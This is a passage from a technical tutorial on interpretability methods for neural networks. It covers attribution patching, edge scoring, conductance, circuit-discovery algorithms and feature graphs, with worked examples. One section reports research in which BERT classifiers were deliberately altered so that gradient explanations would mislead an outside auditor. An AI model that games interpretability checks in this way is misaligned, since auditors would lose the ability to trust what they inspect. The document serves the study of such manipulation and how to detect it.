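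The product also has to use the change in activation rather than the activation itself. If we added 100 to a neuron's activation and adjusted the next layer's bias to compensate, the network would compute the same function, but gradient times activation would change by 100 times the gradient. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) demonstrates this with two networks that classify handwritten digits and give identical outputs. One receives pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives different explanations for the two networks. Integrated gradients, a related method, gives the same explanation for both if it measures each pixel relative to its value in a black image, because the shift cancels.

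### Attribution patching

Multiplying the gradient by the change in activation gives an estimate of the result of activation patching. Let $f(a)$ be the metric when the network runs on the clean input but component $n$ has its activation set to $a$. Activation patching measures $f(a_{\text{corrupted}}) - f(a_{\text{clean}})$ by running the network again. Alternatively, we can expand $f$ as a Taylor series around the clean activation:

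$$f(a_{\text{corrupted}}) = f(a_{\text{clean}}) + (a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\, \nabla f(a_{\text{clean}}) + \dots$$

The remaining terms depend on how the slope of $f$ changes between the two activations. If we drop them and subtract $f(a_{\text{clean}})$ from both sides, we get the attribution patching estimate of the effect $I(n)$:

$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(x_{\text{corrupted}}) - n(x_{\text{clean}})\big)^{\top} \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial n}\right|_{x_{\text{clean}}}$$

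If $f$ is linear, the estimate is exact.

A component's output is usually a vector, so the product is a dot product and the direction of the change matters. If the gradient is (3, 0) and the activation changes by (0, 5), the estimated effect is zero, even though both vectors are large. A negative estimated effect means that corrupting the component should lower the metric, so the component supports the correct answer.

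Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced the method under this name for patching clean activations into a corrupted run, with the gradient taken from the corrupted run. Kramár and colleagues patch corrupted activations into a clean run, as in the formula above. The two estimates can differ because they use the slope of $f$ at different points.

The estimate is fast because the gradient at every component comes from the same backward pass. One forward pass records the clean activations and another the corrupted ones. After that, each component needs only a subtraction and a dot product. Nanda estimates that for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers with 25 heads each, attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster than patching every head separately at each position of a 100-token prompt. Patching separately takes 120,000 forward passes, while attribution patching takes the equivalent of about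 four, since a backward pass takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes. Nanda concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a researcher could patch whole heads first and split only the important ones by position.

Since the estimate is linear, scores can also be added together. The score of an attention layer is the sum of its heads' scores, and the score of a head over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position. Adding scores doesn't work across layers. A head in layer 8 may change only because a head in layer 7 did, and adding their scores would count part of the same effect twice.

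Nanda compared the estimates with activation patching on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. They matched well for head outputs, for the queries, keys, values and attention patterns within heads, and for most layer outputs, but poorly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. Nanda's explanation is that a linear approximation needs a small change, and LayerNorm means that the change must be small relative to the rest of the residual stream, which is never true when the entire stream is replaced. The first MLP layer seems to extend the token embeddings, and there is no reason to expect a straight line between the embeddings of two names to be meaningful in the network.

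Two choices in how researchers apply the formula also affect the results:

- **Averaging over prompts.** A component may raise the metric by 1 on one prompt pair and lower it by 1 on another. Averaging first gives a score of 0, while taking absolute values first gives 1. Kramár and colleagues take absolute values first, so that a component whose effect varies in sign does not drop out of the ranking.
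- **The metric.** Some researchers measure the effect of patching by the KL divergence, a non-negative measure of how far the patched network's output distribution is from the original one. Before any patching, the KL divergence is zero, which is its minimum, so its gradient is zero too. Attribution patching then gives every component a score of zero.

Nanda recommends using the method to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervening. Kramár and colleagues turn this into a procedure by applying activation patching to components one at a time, from the highest estimate to the lowest. This removes components whose effects were overestimated, but it can miss those whose effects were underestimated, because the researcher may stop before reaching them.

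### Scoring edges

A component's score doesn't show which later components use its output. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) therefore applied the same estimate to edges and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). Patching the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ gives $v$ the corrupted output of $u$, while every other component still receives the clean output.

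It might seem that each edge needs its own gradient. However, the input to $v$ is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so a small change in one term has the same effect as an equal change in the sum. The gradient for every edge into $v$ is then simply the gradient at the input of $v$:

$$\hat{I}(u \to v) = \big(z_u^{\text{corrupted}} - z_u^{\text{clean}}\big)^{\top} \frac{\partial M}{\partial\, \text{in}_v}$$

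where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ and $\text{in}_v$ is the input to $v$. For an attention head, the queries, keys and values count as separate inputs. The backward pass already computes the gradients at all these inputs, so EAP needs the same two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are. Syed and colleagues then rank the edges by absolute score and keep the top $k$.

For example, suppose the output of $u$ changes by (0.2, −1). If the gradient at the input of $v$ is (3, 0.5), the edge from $u$ to $v$ scores 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. If another component $w$ has an input gradient of (0, −2), the edge from $u$ to $w$ scores 2. The score of $u$ as a component is the sum of the signed scores of all the edges leaving it, so a component can score near zero even if it has two strong edges with opposite signs.

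*MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) applied EAP to connections between single neurons in a network that computes shortest paths. Earlier theoretical work predicted that the network's best circuit would consist of ten parameters, out of 18,240 edges in the graph. EAP and a variant based on integrated gradients both found this circuit. The only scoring method that failed used the gradient of the loss with respect to each connection's weight, probably because a connection with a weight near zero carries almost no signal but may still have a large gradient, since the output would change if the weight grew. However, the test was easy, because ranking the connections by the size of their weights also found the circuit.

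### Conductance

Conductance is an earlier way to combine a neuron's gradient with the change in its activation. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, move the input gradually from a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual input $x$. At each point they use the chain rule to measure how much of the change in the output $F$ passes through neuron $y$:

$$\text{Cond}^y(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\, \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

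Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way from $x'$ to $x$, and both derivatives are taken at that point. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, noticed that the sum over inputs is just the rate at which $y$ changes along the line. Conductance then simplifies to

$$\text{Cond}^y(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\, \frac{dy}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha \;\approx\; \sum_{k=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\right|_{x^{(k)}} \big(y(x^{(k)}) - y(x^{(k-1)})\big)$$

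where $x^{(0)}, \dots, x^{(m)}$ are evenly spaced inputs from $x'$ to $x$. With a single step ($m = 1$), this is the gradient at the actual input multiplied by the difference between the actual and baseline activations. If the baseline is the corrupted input, we have the attribution patching score with its sign reversed, because conductance measures the change towards the clean input and patching the change away from it.

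Taking many steps gives conductance two advantages. The conductances in a layer add up to the total change in the output, and a neuron whose gradient is zero at the actual input can still get credit for changes earlier on the line. But conductance also measures something different from attribution patching. It moves the whole input at once and divides the credit for the output change among the neurons, while patching changes one component and shows what the network loses without it. Suppose the output is $y_1 y_2$ and both neurons go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. Each neuron has a conductance of 0.5, half the total change of 1. Setting either neuron back to 0 lowers the output by the full 1, exactly as attribution patching predicts.

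Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with three other scores on an image classifier. For each of 100 images and each of the four methods, they took the ten filters that the method ranked highest, removed them one at a time, and measured how far the score of the predicted class fell. (A filter is a group of neurons that look for the same pattern in different parts of the image.) In a separate test, they trained simple classifiers to distinguish five classes using only the 5 or 20 filters that each method ranked highest:

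| Score | Correlation with the effect of ablation | Accuracy with 5 filters | Accuracy with 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 46.5% | 60.5% |
| Averaged gradient (internal influence) | 0.49 | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 56.9% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 68.9% | 87.8% |

Leino and colleagues used internal influence to find neurons for recognising a class. Shrikumar and colleagues say the measure performs poorly because it ignores how large the activations are. It can also get the sign wrong. If $y = -x$ and the output equals $y$, then raising $x$ from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1, but the influence of $y$ is +1.

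Gradient times activation has the highest correlation in the table. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider this partly an artefact, because removing filters one at a time is much like computing a gradient with a large step, but that similarity is an advantage for predicting the result of patching. Ablation here sets a filter's output to zero, so gradient times activation is the attribution patching estimate for a corrupted activation of zero. The correlations cover only the ten filters that each method ranked highest, so they don't show how well gradient times activation predicts the effect of removing lower-ranked filters.

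In another comparison, on a digit classifier, Shrikumar and colleagues ablated the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from the baseline and compared the change in the output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the first layer, the mean error was 457.3 for gradient times activation difference and 457.9 for conductance, so conductance's extra steps did not improve the prediction. The product took 14 seconds to compute and conductance took 564. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against expecting the same result elsewhere, because the product fails when the gradient is close to zero at the actual input.

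### Good circuit recovery with weak correlation

Syed and colleagues tested EAP on three tasks whose circuits other researchers had already worked out by hand: indirect object identification, Greater-Than, and Docstring, in which a small transformer completes the documentation of a Python function. They compared it mainly with ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), which works through the graph and uses activation patching to decide whether to remove each edge. At every possible cut-off, they measured the proportion of the known circuit's edges that each method found and the proportion of other edges it wrongly included.

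EAP did best on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence as its metric did best on the third. Averaged over the tasks, EAP recovered the circuits better than any earlier automated method. On indirect object identification, only six edges outside the known circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. The scores also had the expected signs for the name mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output. Corrupting their edges lowered the logit difference. But for several kinds of head earlier in the circuit, the scores centred on zero, so EAP identified the last steps of the circuit more clearly than the first.

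Syed and colleagues then asked whether EAP did well because it estimates activation patching accurately. On Docstring, where the model was small enough to patch every edge, the estimates were inaccurate. A linear fit between the two sets of scores had an $R^2$ of 0.27, meaning that one set explains only 27% of the variation in the other. The slope was 0.531, which they interpret as EAP overestimating effects by about a factor of two.

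The slope does not support that interpretation. In ordinary least-squares regression, the slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two sets' standard deviations. An $R^2$ of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, so a slope of 0.531 implies that the two sets of scores vary by almost the same amount. Swapping the axes would give a slope of about 0.51, which by the same reasoning would mean that activation patching overestimates EAP by a factor of two. The low slope mainly reflects scatter. Some outliers are real overestimates, and those examined all involve edges from the token or position embeddings. Along these edges, the metric changes quickly at first and then levels off as the activation moves towards its corrupted value, so the initial slope exaggerates the total effect.

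A method can recover a circuit well with such inaccurate estimates because recovery depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose four edges have true effects of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and estimates of 0.5, 1.5, 0 and 0. The $R^2$ is only 0.24, but any cut-off between 0 and 0.5 separates the two edges that have an effect from the other two. Similarly, a few badly overestimated edges can greatly lower the correlation on Docstring without much effect on which edges score above the cut-off.

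The two results also use different standards, which can conflict. The correlation compares EAP with activation patching, while the recovery test compares it with circuits that people put together from many kinds of evidence. GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over when a name mover head fails, so patching the name mover may change the output very little. Nanda observes that a linear estimate will probably still flag such redundant heads, because it does not fully account for the compensation. The estimate would then be inaccurate about the patching effect but agree better with the human circuit, which includes both the name movers and their backups. Syed and colleagues did not test whether this explains any of EAP's advantage, and they acknowledge that the human circuits are imperfect.

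The rankings are not always reliable. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) scored components in five more recent language models on six tasks, using two methods derived from attribution patching. Both methods multiply the activation difference by a signal sent backwards from the output, but one averages gradients over several points and the other uses a modified propagation rule. The rank correlation between the two methods' scores averaged only 0.36, so at least one method must rank many components differently from activation patching.

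Syed and colleagues got better results on Docstring when they first used EAP to discard most of the edges and then ran ACDC on the rest. This approach uses the fast estimate only to narrow the search, which requires less accuracy than choosing the final circuit.

### Gradients detached from predictions

Attribution patching assumes that the gradient of the metric reflects how the network makes its prediction. Two results from 2020 show that this assumption can fail.

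Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit of a classifier. The softmax then gives

$$\frac{e^{f_i(x) + g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x) + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\, e^{f_i(x)}}{e^{g(x)} \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

so the probabilities stay the same for every input. The gradient of each logit, however, changes by the gradient of $g$. Since $g$ can be any function, the gradient of a single logit can take any value without any change in the network's predictions. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) makes the same point about pairs of models that behave identically near a given input.

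A logit difference avoids the problem because $g$ cancels:

$$\big(f_a(x) + g(x)\big) - \big(f_b(x) + g(x)\big) = f_a(x) - f_b(x)$$

Suppose the logits of "Mary" and "John" have gradients of 2 and 0.5 at some component, and $g$ has a gradient of 10 there. Adding $g$ to both logits changes their gradients to 12 and 10.5, but the gradient of the logit difference stays at 1.5. Activation patching needs the same precaution, because a single-logit metric would include the change in $g$. With more than two classes, subtracting the mean of all the logits also works. Shrikumar and colleagues made an equivalent correction in their digit experiment.

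Srinivas and Fleuret also ask why logit gradients look meaningful in ordinary networks when they could be anything. They suggest that the gradients reflect an implicit model of what images of each class look like, which differs from how the network tells the classes apart. When they trained image classifiers to make this implicit model more accurate, the gradients became better at identifying unimportant pixels.

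The logit difference removes only what all the logits share, so it does not help when one part of a network has a steep slope but hardly changes the output. A ripple of height 0.001 can have a slope of 10 if it is narrow enough, and that slope would dominate a gradient of 1 from the rest of the network.

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) showed in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* that this can happen in full-sized language classifiers. They altered models based on BERT so that a part with almost no effect on the predictions dominated the gradients. The altered models gave the same answer as the originals in 99% of cases on sentiment analysis and 98% on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The first word of the text had the highest gradient score in 8.3% of cases in the original sentiment model and in 99.5% in the altered one, whatever the word was.

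These scores were already products of the gradient and the word's embedding, so multiplying by the activation does not solve the problem. When the gradient was averaged over slightly noisy copies of the input, the first word still ranked highest in 98.3% of cases. With integrated gradients, it ranked highest in only 2.8% of cases, compared with 2.2% in the original model, although the figure rose to 47.8% in one variant. Integrated gradients averages gradients along the path from a baseline to the input, so a slope that exists only near the input has less weight.

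Wang, Tuyls and colleagues built these models deliberately, to show how a developer could mislead an outside auditor, and their results do not suggest that ordinary training produces anything so extreme. But they do show that gradient scores can be wrong even when the model predicts well and the high scores form a clear pattern. Activation patching should expose the problem, because replacing activations in a part of the model that barely affects the output should barely change the metric, however high its gradient scores are.

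## Grouping scored components into a connected subgraph

Scoring gives every edge a number, and most are close to zero. To propose a circuit, researchers have to decide which edges to keep and make sure they form routes from the input to the output. Different rules for doing this can produce quite different subgraphs from the same scores.

### Cut-offs and connectivity

The simplest rule keeps every edge whose score is above a threshold, but the right threshold depends on the metric. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.80 on clean prompts for indirect object identification (IOI) and 0.03 on corrupted ones. For subject-verb agreement, the probability difference was 0.16 on clean prompts and −0.16 on corrupted ones. An edge with an effect of 0.1 therefore accounts for about 3% of the gap between clean and corrupted prompts on IOI and 31% on agreement.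 Keeping a fixed number of edges avoids this problem, but the number is arbitrary. Hanna and colleagues tried sizes from 30 to 2,000 edges and aimed for a small subgraph that kept at least 85% of the model's performance.

Neither rule ensures that the selected edges connect. Suppose a network has two inputs, C and D, two components, A and B, and four edges:

| Edge | Score |
|---|---|
| A to output | 0.9 |
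| D to B | 0.8 |
| B to output | 0.2 |
| C to A | 0.1 |

The top two edges don't form a complete route, because A has no incoming edge and B has no outgoing edge. Adding the third edge completes the route from D through B to the output, but A still has no incoming edge. Hanna and colleagues remove any component that has no incoming or no outgoing edge in the subgraph, and repeat until no such components remain. Here, this removes the edge from A to the output, even though it has the highest score. A stays in the subgraph only if we keep all four edges.

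The rule follows from how researchers test a subgraph. They run the network with corrupted values on all the edges outside it. If all of a component's inputs are outside the subgraph, the component computes its corrupted output, so including its edge to the network's output makes no difference. Including a component also makes no difference if all its outgoing edges are outside the subgraph.

To lose fewer edges in this way, Hanna and colleagues grow the subgraph backwards from the output:

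1. Start with the output alone.
2. Look at every unused edge that leads into a component already in the subgraph. Add the one with the highest absolute score, along with the component it comes from.
3. Repeat until the subgraph has the chosen number of edges, then remove any component without an input.

Every component now has a route to the output, but not necessarily from the input. In the example, the procedure adds the edge from A to the output, then the edge from B to the output (because 0.2 is higher than 0.1), then the edge from D to B. If it stops after two edges, removing the components without inputs leaves nothing. If it stops after three, the result is the same as taking the top three. Growing forwards from the inputs would find the complete route through B after two edges, but it can leave components that never reach the output. Hanna and colleagues think that finding the best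 connected subgraph exactly is probably NP-hard, which would make a fast method for large graphs unlikely to exist. They found that greedy growth gave more faithful subgraphs than taking the top edges.

A component can have a strong output edge and only weak input edges for two reasons. Its input may come from many places. If 50 components each contributed 0.018 to A, the total would be 0.9, but no single edge would pass a cut-off of 0.1. The component may also be nonlinear. If it simply multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, the scores going in and coming out have the same total:

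$$(\Delta\text{in}\,W)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial\,\text{out}} \;=\; \Delta\text{in}\cdot\left(\frac{\partial M}{\partial\,\text{out}}\,W^{\top}\right) \;=\; \Delta\text{in}\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial\,\text{in}}$$

Here $\Delta\text{in}$ is the change in the component's input between the clean and corrupted runs. The left side is the total score of the outgoing edges, and the right side is the total score of the incoming edges. With a single incoming edge, A can have a score of 0.1 going in and 0.9 coming out only if it is nonlinear.

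A single underestimated edge near the input can disconnect a large part of the subgraph, even if the scores further on are good. This happened when Hanna and colleagues used edge attribution patching (EAP) on subject-verb agreement. EAP gave too low a score to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer, which they found essential for a faithful subgraph. Many of the attention heads that EAP selected also had no inputs. The clean-up removed every edge when they selected 100 or 200, and 193 edges when they selected 1,000. The other scoring methods gave the embedding edge a high score and avoided the problem.

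### Positive and negative scores

Some components make the model less likely to give the correct answer. Suppose three edges add 1.0, −0.6 and 0.3 to the logit difference, for a total of 0.7. Choosing the two edges with the highest scores gives a subgraph with a logit difference of 1.3, almost twice that of the full model. Choosing the two with the largest absolute scores gives 0.4. The first subgraph performs better but leaves out the edge with the second-largest effect.

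Hanna and colleagues therefore rank edges by absolute score. On IOI, several heads reduce GPT-2 small's preference for the correct name, and these heads are part of how the model does the task. A subgraph can also match the full model's performance because two omissions offset each other. When the task was to name an object's category, such as "gems" for diamonds, a variant of EAP found a subgraph of 2,000 edges that performed as well as the full model. Subgraphs chosen using actual activation patching scores performed much worse. Hanna and colleagues warn that the better-performing subgraph may have left out important heads that lower the model's performance.

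### Separate token positions

An attention head may do different work at different words, but automatic methods often add up its scores over the whole prompt. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, identify two resulting errors, which an example with three edges and four token positions illustrates:

| Edge | Scores at the four positions | Sum | Largest absolute score |
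|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5, −5, 0, 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Y | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Z | 0, 0, 6, 0 | 6 | 6 |

Y ranks first by the sum because it has a small effect at every position. X ranks last and drops out because its scores cancel, even though it has a strong effect at two positions.

Haklay and colleagues measured both errors on IOI in GPT-2 small. For the first, they compared adding signed scores over positions with adding absolute scores, and 17.1% of the edges in the top 1% differed, against 3.9% between subsets of the data scored with the same rule. For the second, they compared the sum of absolute scores with the largest score at any position, and 17.5% differed, against 3.6% between subsets. Merging positions therefore changes the top edges much more than sampling does, though most of them stay the same.

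Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), scores each edge separately at each position. It also adds edges between positions, which run through attention. To score one of these, they replace a single query, key or value with its corrupted value, recompute the head's output, and multiply the change by the gradient at that output:

$$\hat{I} = \big(z_h^{*} - z_h\big)^{\top}\frac{\partial M}{\partial z_h}$$

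where $z_h$ is the head's clean output and $z_h^{*}$ is its output after the replacement. Because they recompute the softmax, the linear approximation only applies to what happens after the head.

On the Greater-Than task, position-aware subgraphs were about as faithful as subgraphs that merge positions, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of the reduction arises because a merged subgraph must include an edge at every position even if the network uses it at only one. Leaving out the unused positions is also useful, because the smaller subgraph shows where each step happens.

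When prompts differ in length, the fifth token may be a name in one prompt and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues solve this problem with a schema, a list of labelled spans that occur in the same order in every prompt. For example, "War" and "Black Plague" can both be the subject span, even though one has more tokens. The method adds the scores within each span, averages these sums over the prompts, and builds the subgraph from the spans.

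They also had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write and apply the schemas. The results improved when they told it which tokens had high gradient scores in the network under study. For Greater-Than, the schema written without this information put all four digits of the start year into one span. With it, the schema separated the century from the last two digits, which the task depends on, as a human-written schema did. Across Greater-Than, IOI and a gender-bias task, subgraphs from the model's schemas were about as faithful as those from human schemas.

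Schemas do not remove cancellation entirely, because Haklay and colleagues still add signed scores within each span and across prompts. The fixed order of spans also limits the use of schemas on ordinary text, where the same information can come in many orders.

### Choosing edges together

All the rules so far score each edge with the rest of the network intact. This fails when edges depend on each other. If either of two edges is enough to produce the answer, removing one changes nothing, so both get a score of zero. A method that drops low-scoring edges drops both, and the behaviour disappears.

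Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues introduced in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), chooses all the edges at once. Each edge from component $j$ to component $i$ gets a mask $m_{ji}$ between 0 and 1, and the input to component $i$ becomes

$$\text{in}_i = \sum_j \big( m_{ji}\, z_j + (1 - m_{ji})\, z_j^{\text{corrupted}} \big)$$

where $z_j$ is the output of component $j$ in the current run. A mask of 1 keeps the edge and a mask of 0 replaces its value with the corrupted one. The network's weights stay fixed. Gradient descent adjusts only the masks, to reduce the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the masked model's while a penalty pushes towards fewer edges. At the end, masks above a cut-off such as 0.5 become 1 and the rest become 0.

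Edge Pruning is closely related to EAP. Differentiating the formula with respect to one mask, for a metric $M$, gives

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial m_{ji}} = \big(z_j - z_j^{\text{corrupted}}\big)^{\top} \frac{\partial M}{\partial\,\text{in}_i}$$

When every mask is 1, this gradient is the EAP score with its sign reversed. EAP computes it once, on the full network, and ranks the edges by it. Edge Pruning recomputes it after every adjustment, so the gradient for one edge reflects which others have already been removed. In the example with two redundant edges, removing one makes the other essential, and the remaining edge's gradient then rises.

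Edge Pruning also doesn't need a separate rule for connectivity. If a component has only corrupted inputs, each edge from it carries the corrupted value regardless of the edge's mask. Keeping such an edge can't improve the predictions, so the penalty favours removing it.

To make the optimisation work, Bhaskar and colleagues draw each mask from a random distribution that often gives exactly 0 or exactly 1, so the masks in training are closer to the final on-or-off choice. They also give each component its own mask, which can remove all its outgoing edges together, because the method had trouble removing enough edges with edge masks alone. The main drawback is that the method needs more memory. Each component receives a different mixture of earlier outputs, so these outputs have to be stored separately instead of as a single running total.

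They compared three methods on IOI prompts from 30 templates, with each method removing about 96.6% of the edges in GPT-2 small. ACDC is the search that tests edges by activation patching:

| Method | KL divergence, 200 prompts | Time (seconds) | KL divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 | Too slow to run | |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 | 3.78 | 12,260 |
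| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 | 0.20 | 3,042 |

Choosing at random between the two names would give a KL divergence of about 0.69, so the ACDC and EAP subgraphs did worse than guessing on this measure. The measure favours Edge Pruning, which minimises KL divergence directly, but Bhaskar and colleagues tested on separate prompts, and the Edge Pruning subgraphs also had higher logit differences. On simpler tasks, such as IOI with a single template, the gap between the methods was much smaller. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that scoring edges one at a time is a good enough approximation for these tasks.

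Bhaskar and colleagues also describe Edge Pruning as the fastest method on 100,000 prompts. That comparison matters little in practice, because EAP's result did not improve with more prompts. A researcher using EAP could stop after 200 prompts and 21 seconds.

Edge Pruning also works on larger models. In CodeLlama-13B, which has about 3.9 million edges, Bhaskar and colleagues looked for the subgraph that evaluates expressions such as "(not False) and True". When the prompt gave instructions, a subgraph of 1,041 edges reached 79.25% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. When the prompt gave worked examples instead, a subgraph of 1,464 edges reached 87.25%, compared with 89.25%. The two subgraphs shared 653 edges, about 1,700 times as many as chance would predict, which suggests that the model uses some of the same mechanisms for both kinds of prompt. The experiment needed 32 high-end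 GPUs, and the subgraphs were still too large for the researchers to interpret in full.

A cheaper option is to use EAP first and optimise afterwards. Syed and colleagues had combined EAP with ACDC in this way, and Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, combine it with Edge Pruning. They set a very low EAP threshold, so that the first stage removes only the edges that look least important. With about 94% of edges removed in GPT-2 small, the results on IOI were:

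| Method | Agreement with the human-made circuit | Logit difference | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.698 | 3.13 | 4 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 2,921 |
| Hybrid | 0.759 | 3.42 | 1,579 |

The hybrid takes 46% less time than Edge Pruning and is nearly as good. It also keeps the S-inhibition heads, which stop the model from outputting the repeated name. These heads affect the output through the name mover heads. Gu and colleagues found that EAP scores the S-inhibition heads too low and drops some of them when few edges are allowed.

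But the second stage can't recover an edge that the first removed. A low threshold keeps some edges whose scores are too small, but still removes those with scores close to zero, like the redundant pair above. Gu and colleagues tested only one task and one model, and say the threshold still needs tuning.

### Graphs of learned features

A subgraph of heads and MLP layers shows where a computation happens, but each of these components may do several unrelated jobs. Researchers can trace finer units by first training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few feature directions:

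$$x = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + \varepsilon$$

Here $f_i$ is how active feature $i$ is, $d_i$ is its direction, and $\varepsilon$ is the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Since each term is a vector added to the others, the attribution patching formula applies to each feature:

$$\hat{I}(i) = \big(f_i^{\text{corrupted}} - f_i^{\text{clean}}\big)\, d_i^{\top} \frac{\partial M}{\partial x}$$

If a feature's activation falls from 4 to 0 and $d_i^{\top}\,\partial M/\partial x$ is 0.3, its score is −1.2. The scores of all the features and the error term add up to the score of the whole vector, so the error term's score is the part of the estimated effect that the features don't explain.

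Marks, Rager and colleagues used this idea in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). According to Hanna and colleagues, the method splits the embeddings, attention blocks, MLP layers and residual stream into thousands of features and connects each feature only to features in the next layer. An effect that skips several layers appears as a chain of residual stream features instead of a single long edge. Marks and colleagues average gradients over several points between the clean and corrupted activations, one layer at a time, so the amount of computation grows with the depth of the network. This is still much faster than ablating every feature.

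Attribution graphs, the kind built in Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, have exact edge weights because they use transcoders and keep the attention weights and normalisation fixed. An attention head then only copies vectors between positions, using constant weights, and normalisation only multiplies by a constant matrix. We can combine everything between a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ into one fixed matrix $J_{st}$. The input to $t$, before its activation function, is then

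$$h_t = b_t + \sum_s a_s\, d_s^{\top} J_{st}\, e_t$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source, $d_s$ the direction it writes, $e_t$ the direction the target reads, and $b_t$ a constant. The sum also covers the embeddings and the error terms. The derivative with respect to $a_s$ is $d_s^{\top} J_{st}\, e_t$, which does not depend on any activation. Multiplying it by $a_s$ therefore gives exactly what the source adds to the target.

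Even an exact edge weight can differ from the effect of an intervention. Suppose the constant is 0.1 and two sources add 1.0 and −0.6, so the target's input is 0.5. Removing the first source lowers the input to −0.5. If the target outputs zero for negative inputs, its activation falls from 0.5 to 0, a change only half as large as the edge weight of 1.0.

Exact edge weights in the replacement model are also weak evidence about how the original model works. The error terms make the replacement reproduce the original's output on the prompt, however poor the transcoders are. If the transcoders output zero on every input, the error terms would contain everything the MLP layers produce. The output would still match and every edge weight would still be exact, but the graph would explain nothing about the MLP layers. A graph with small error terms is more informative, but a transcoder can imitate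 a layer's outputs while computing them differently. Researchers can test for this by changing the original model's activations along a feature's direction and checking whether later activations change as the graph predicts. The same reservation applies to the graphs researchers used in 2026 to study planning and to edit facts.

A graph for one prompt may contain hundreds of features, so analysts usually merge those that seem to have the same meaning and add up the edges between groups. The addition is exact because the effects are linear, but opposite effects within a group cancel. Analysts use their own judgement to decide which features mean the same thing, so a tidy final graph may reflect how they grouped them.

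### Grouping by similar gradients

*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), which looks for parts of the network whose gradients share a pattern, instead of following edges. For scoring, SCA uses paraphrases of each prompt rather than corrupted prompts, which are hard to write for many tasks and can change the result. This relies on the assumption that rewording changes the incidental parts of the gradient and leaves the task-related part.

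SCA uses gradients with respect to the network's weights, unlike most methods covered so far. For a layer that computes $y = xW$, the gradient of the loss $L$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = x^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}$$

with $x$ and $y$ as row vectors. It therefore combines how active the input is with how sensitive the loss is to the output. The units are the attention heads (their value and output matrices) and the two matrices of each MLP layer, which makes 168 in GPT-2 small. All the heads in a layer form one block, and the two MLP matrices form another. The method then has three steps:

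1. For each of 100 prompts, average the gradient over five paraphrases.
2. For each block, put the 100 averaged gradients into a matrix and apply singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which the gradients are largest. Keep the fewest directions that cover 95% of the total squared size, as the columns of a matrix $U$.
3. Score each unit $u$ in block $B$ as

$$I(u) = \left\| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|} \right\| \cdot \frac{\|U_u\|^2}{d_u}$$

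In the formula, $g_i$ is the block's averaged gradient for prompt $i$, $N$ is the number of prompts, $U_u$ contains the rows of $U$ that belong to the unit, and $d_u$ is the number of weights in the unit. The first factor is 1 if the gradients for all prompts point the same way and 0 if they cancel. The second factor is the unit's share of the block's main directions, adjusted for the unit's size.

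Suppose a block has two heads with one weight each, and two prompts give the gradients (4, 3) and (8, 6). Both gradients point along (0.8, 0.6), so the first factor is 1 and the heads score 0.64 and 0.36. If the second gradient were (−8, −6), the main direction would be the same, but both heads would score zero.

The formula gives equal weight to every direction it keeps. Suppose two heads have gradients (4, 3) on one prompt and (4, −3) on another. The main directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which cover 64% and 36% of the total squared size. SCA keeps both, so each head scores 0.8, although the second head's gradient reverses between the prompts. A real block has far more weights than there are prompts, so the effect will usually be weaker, but a minor direction can still count as much as the main one.

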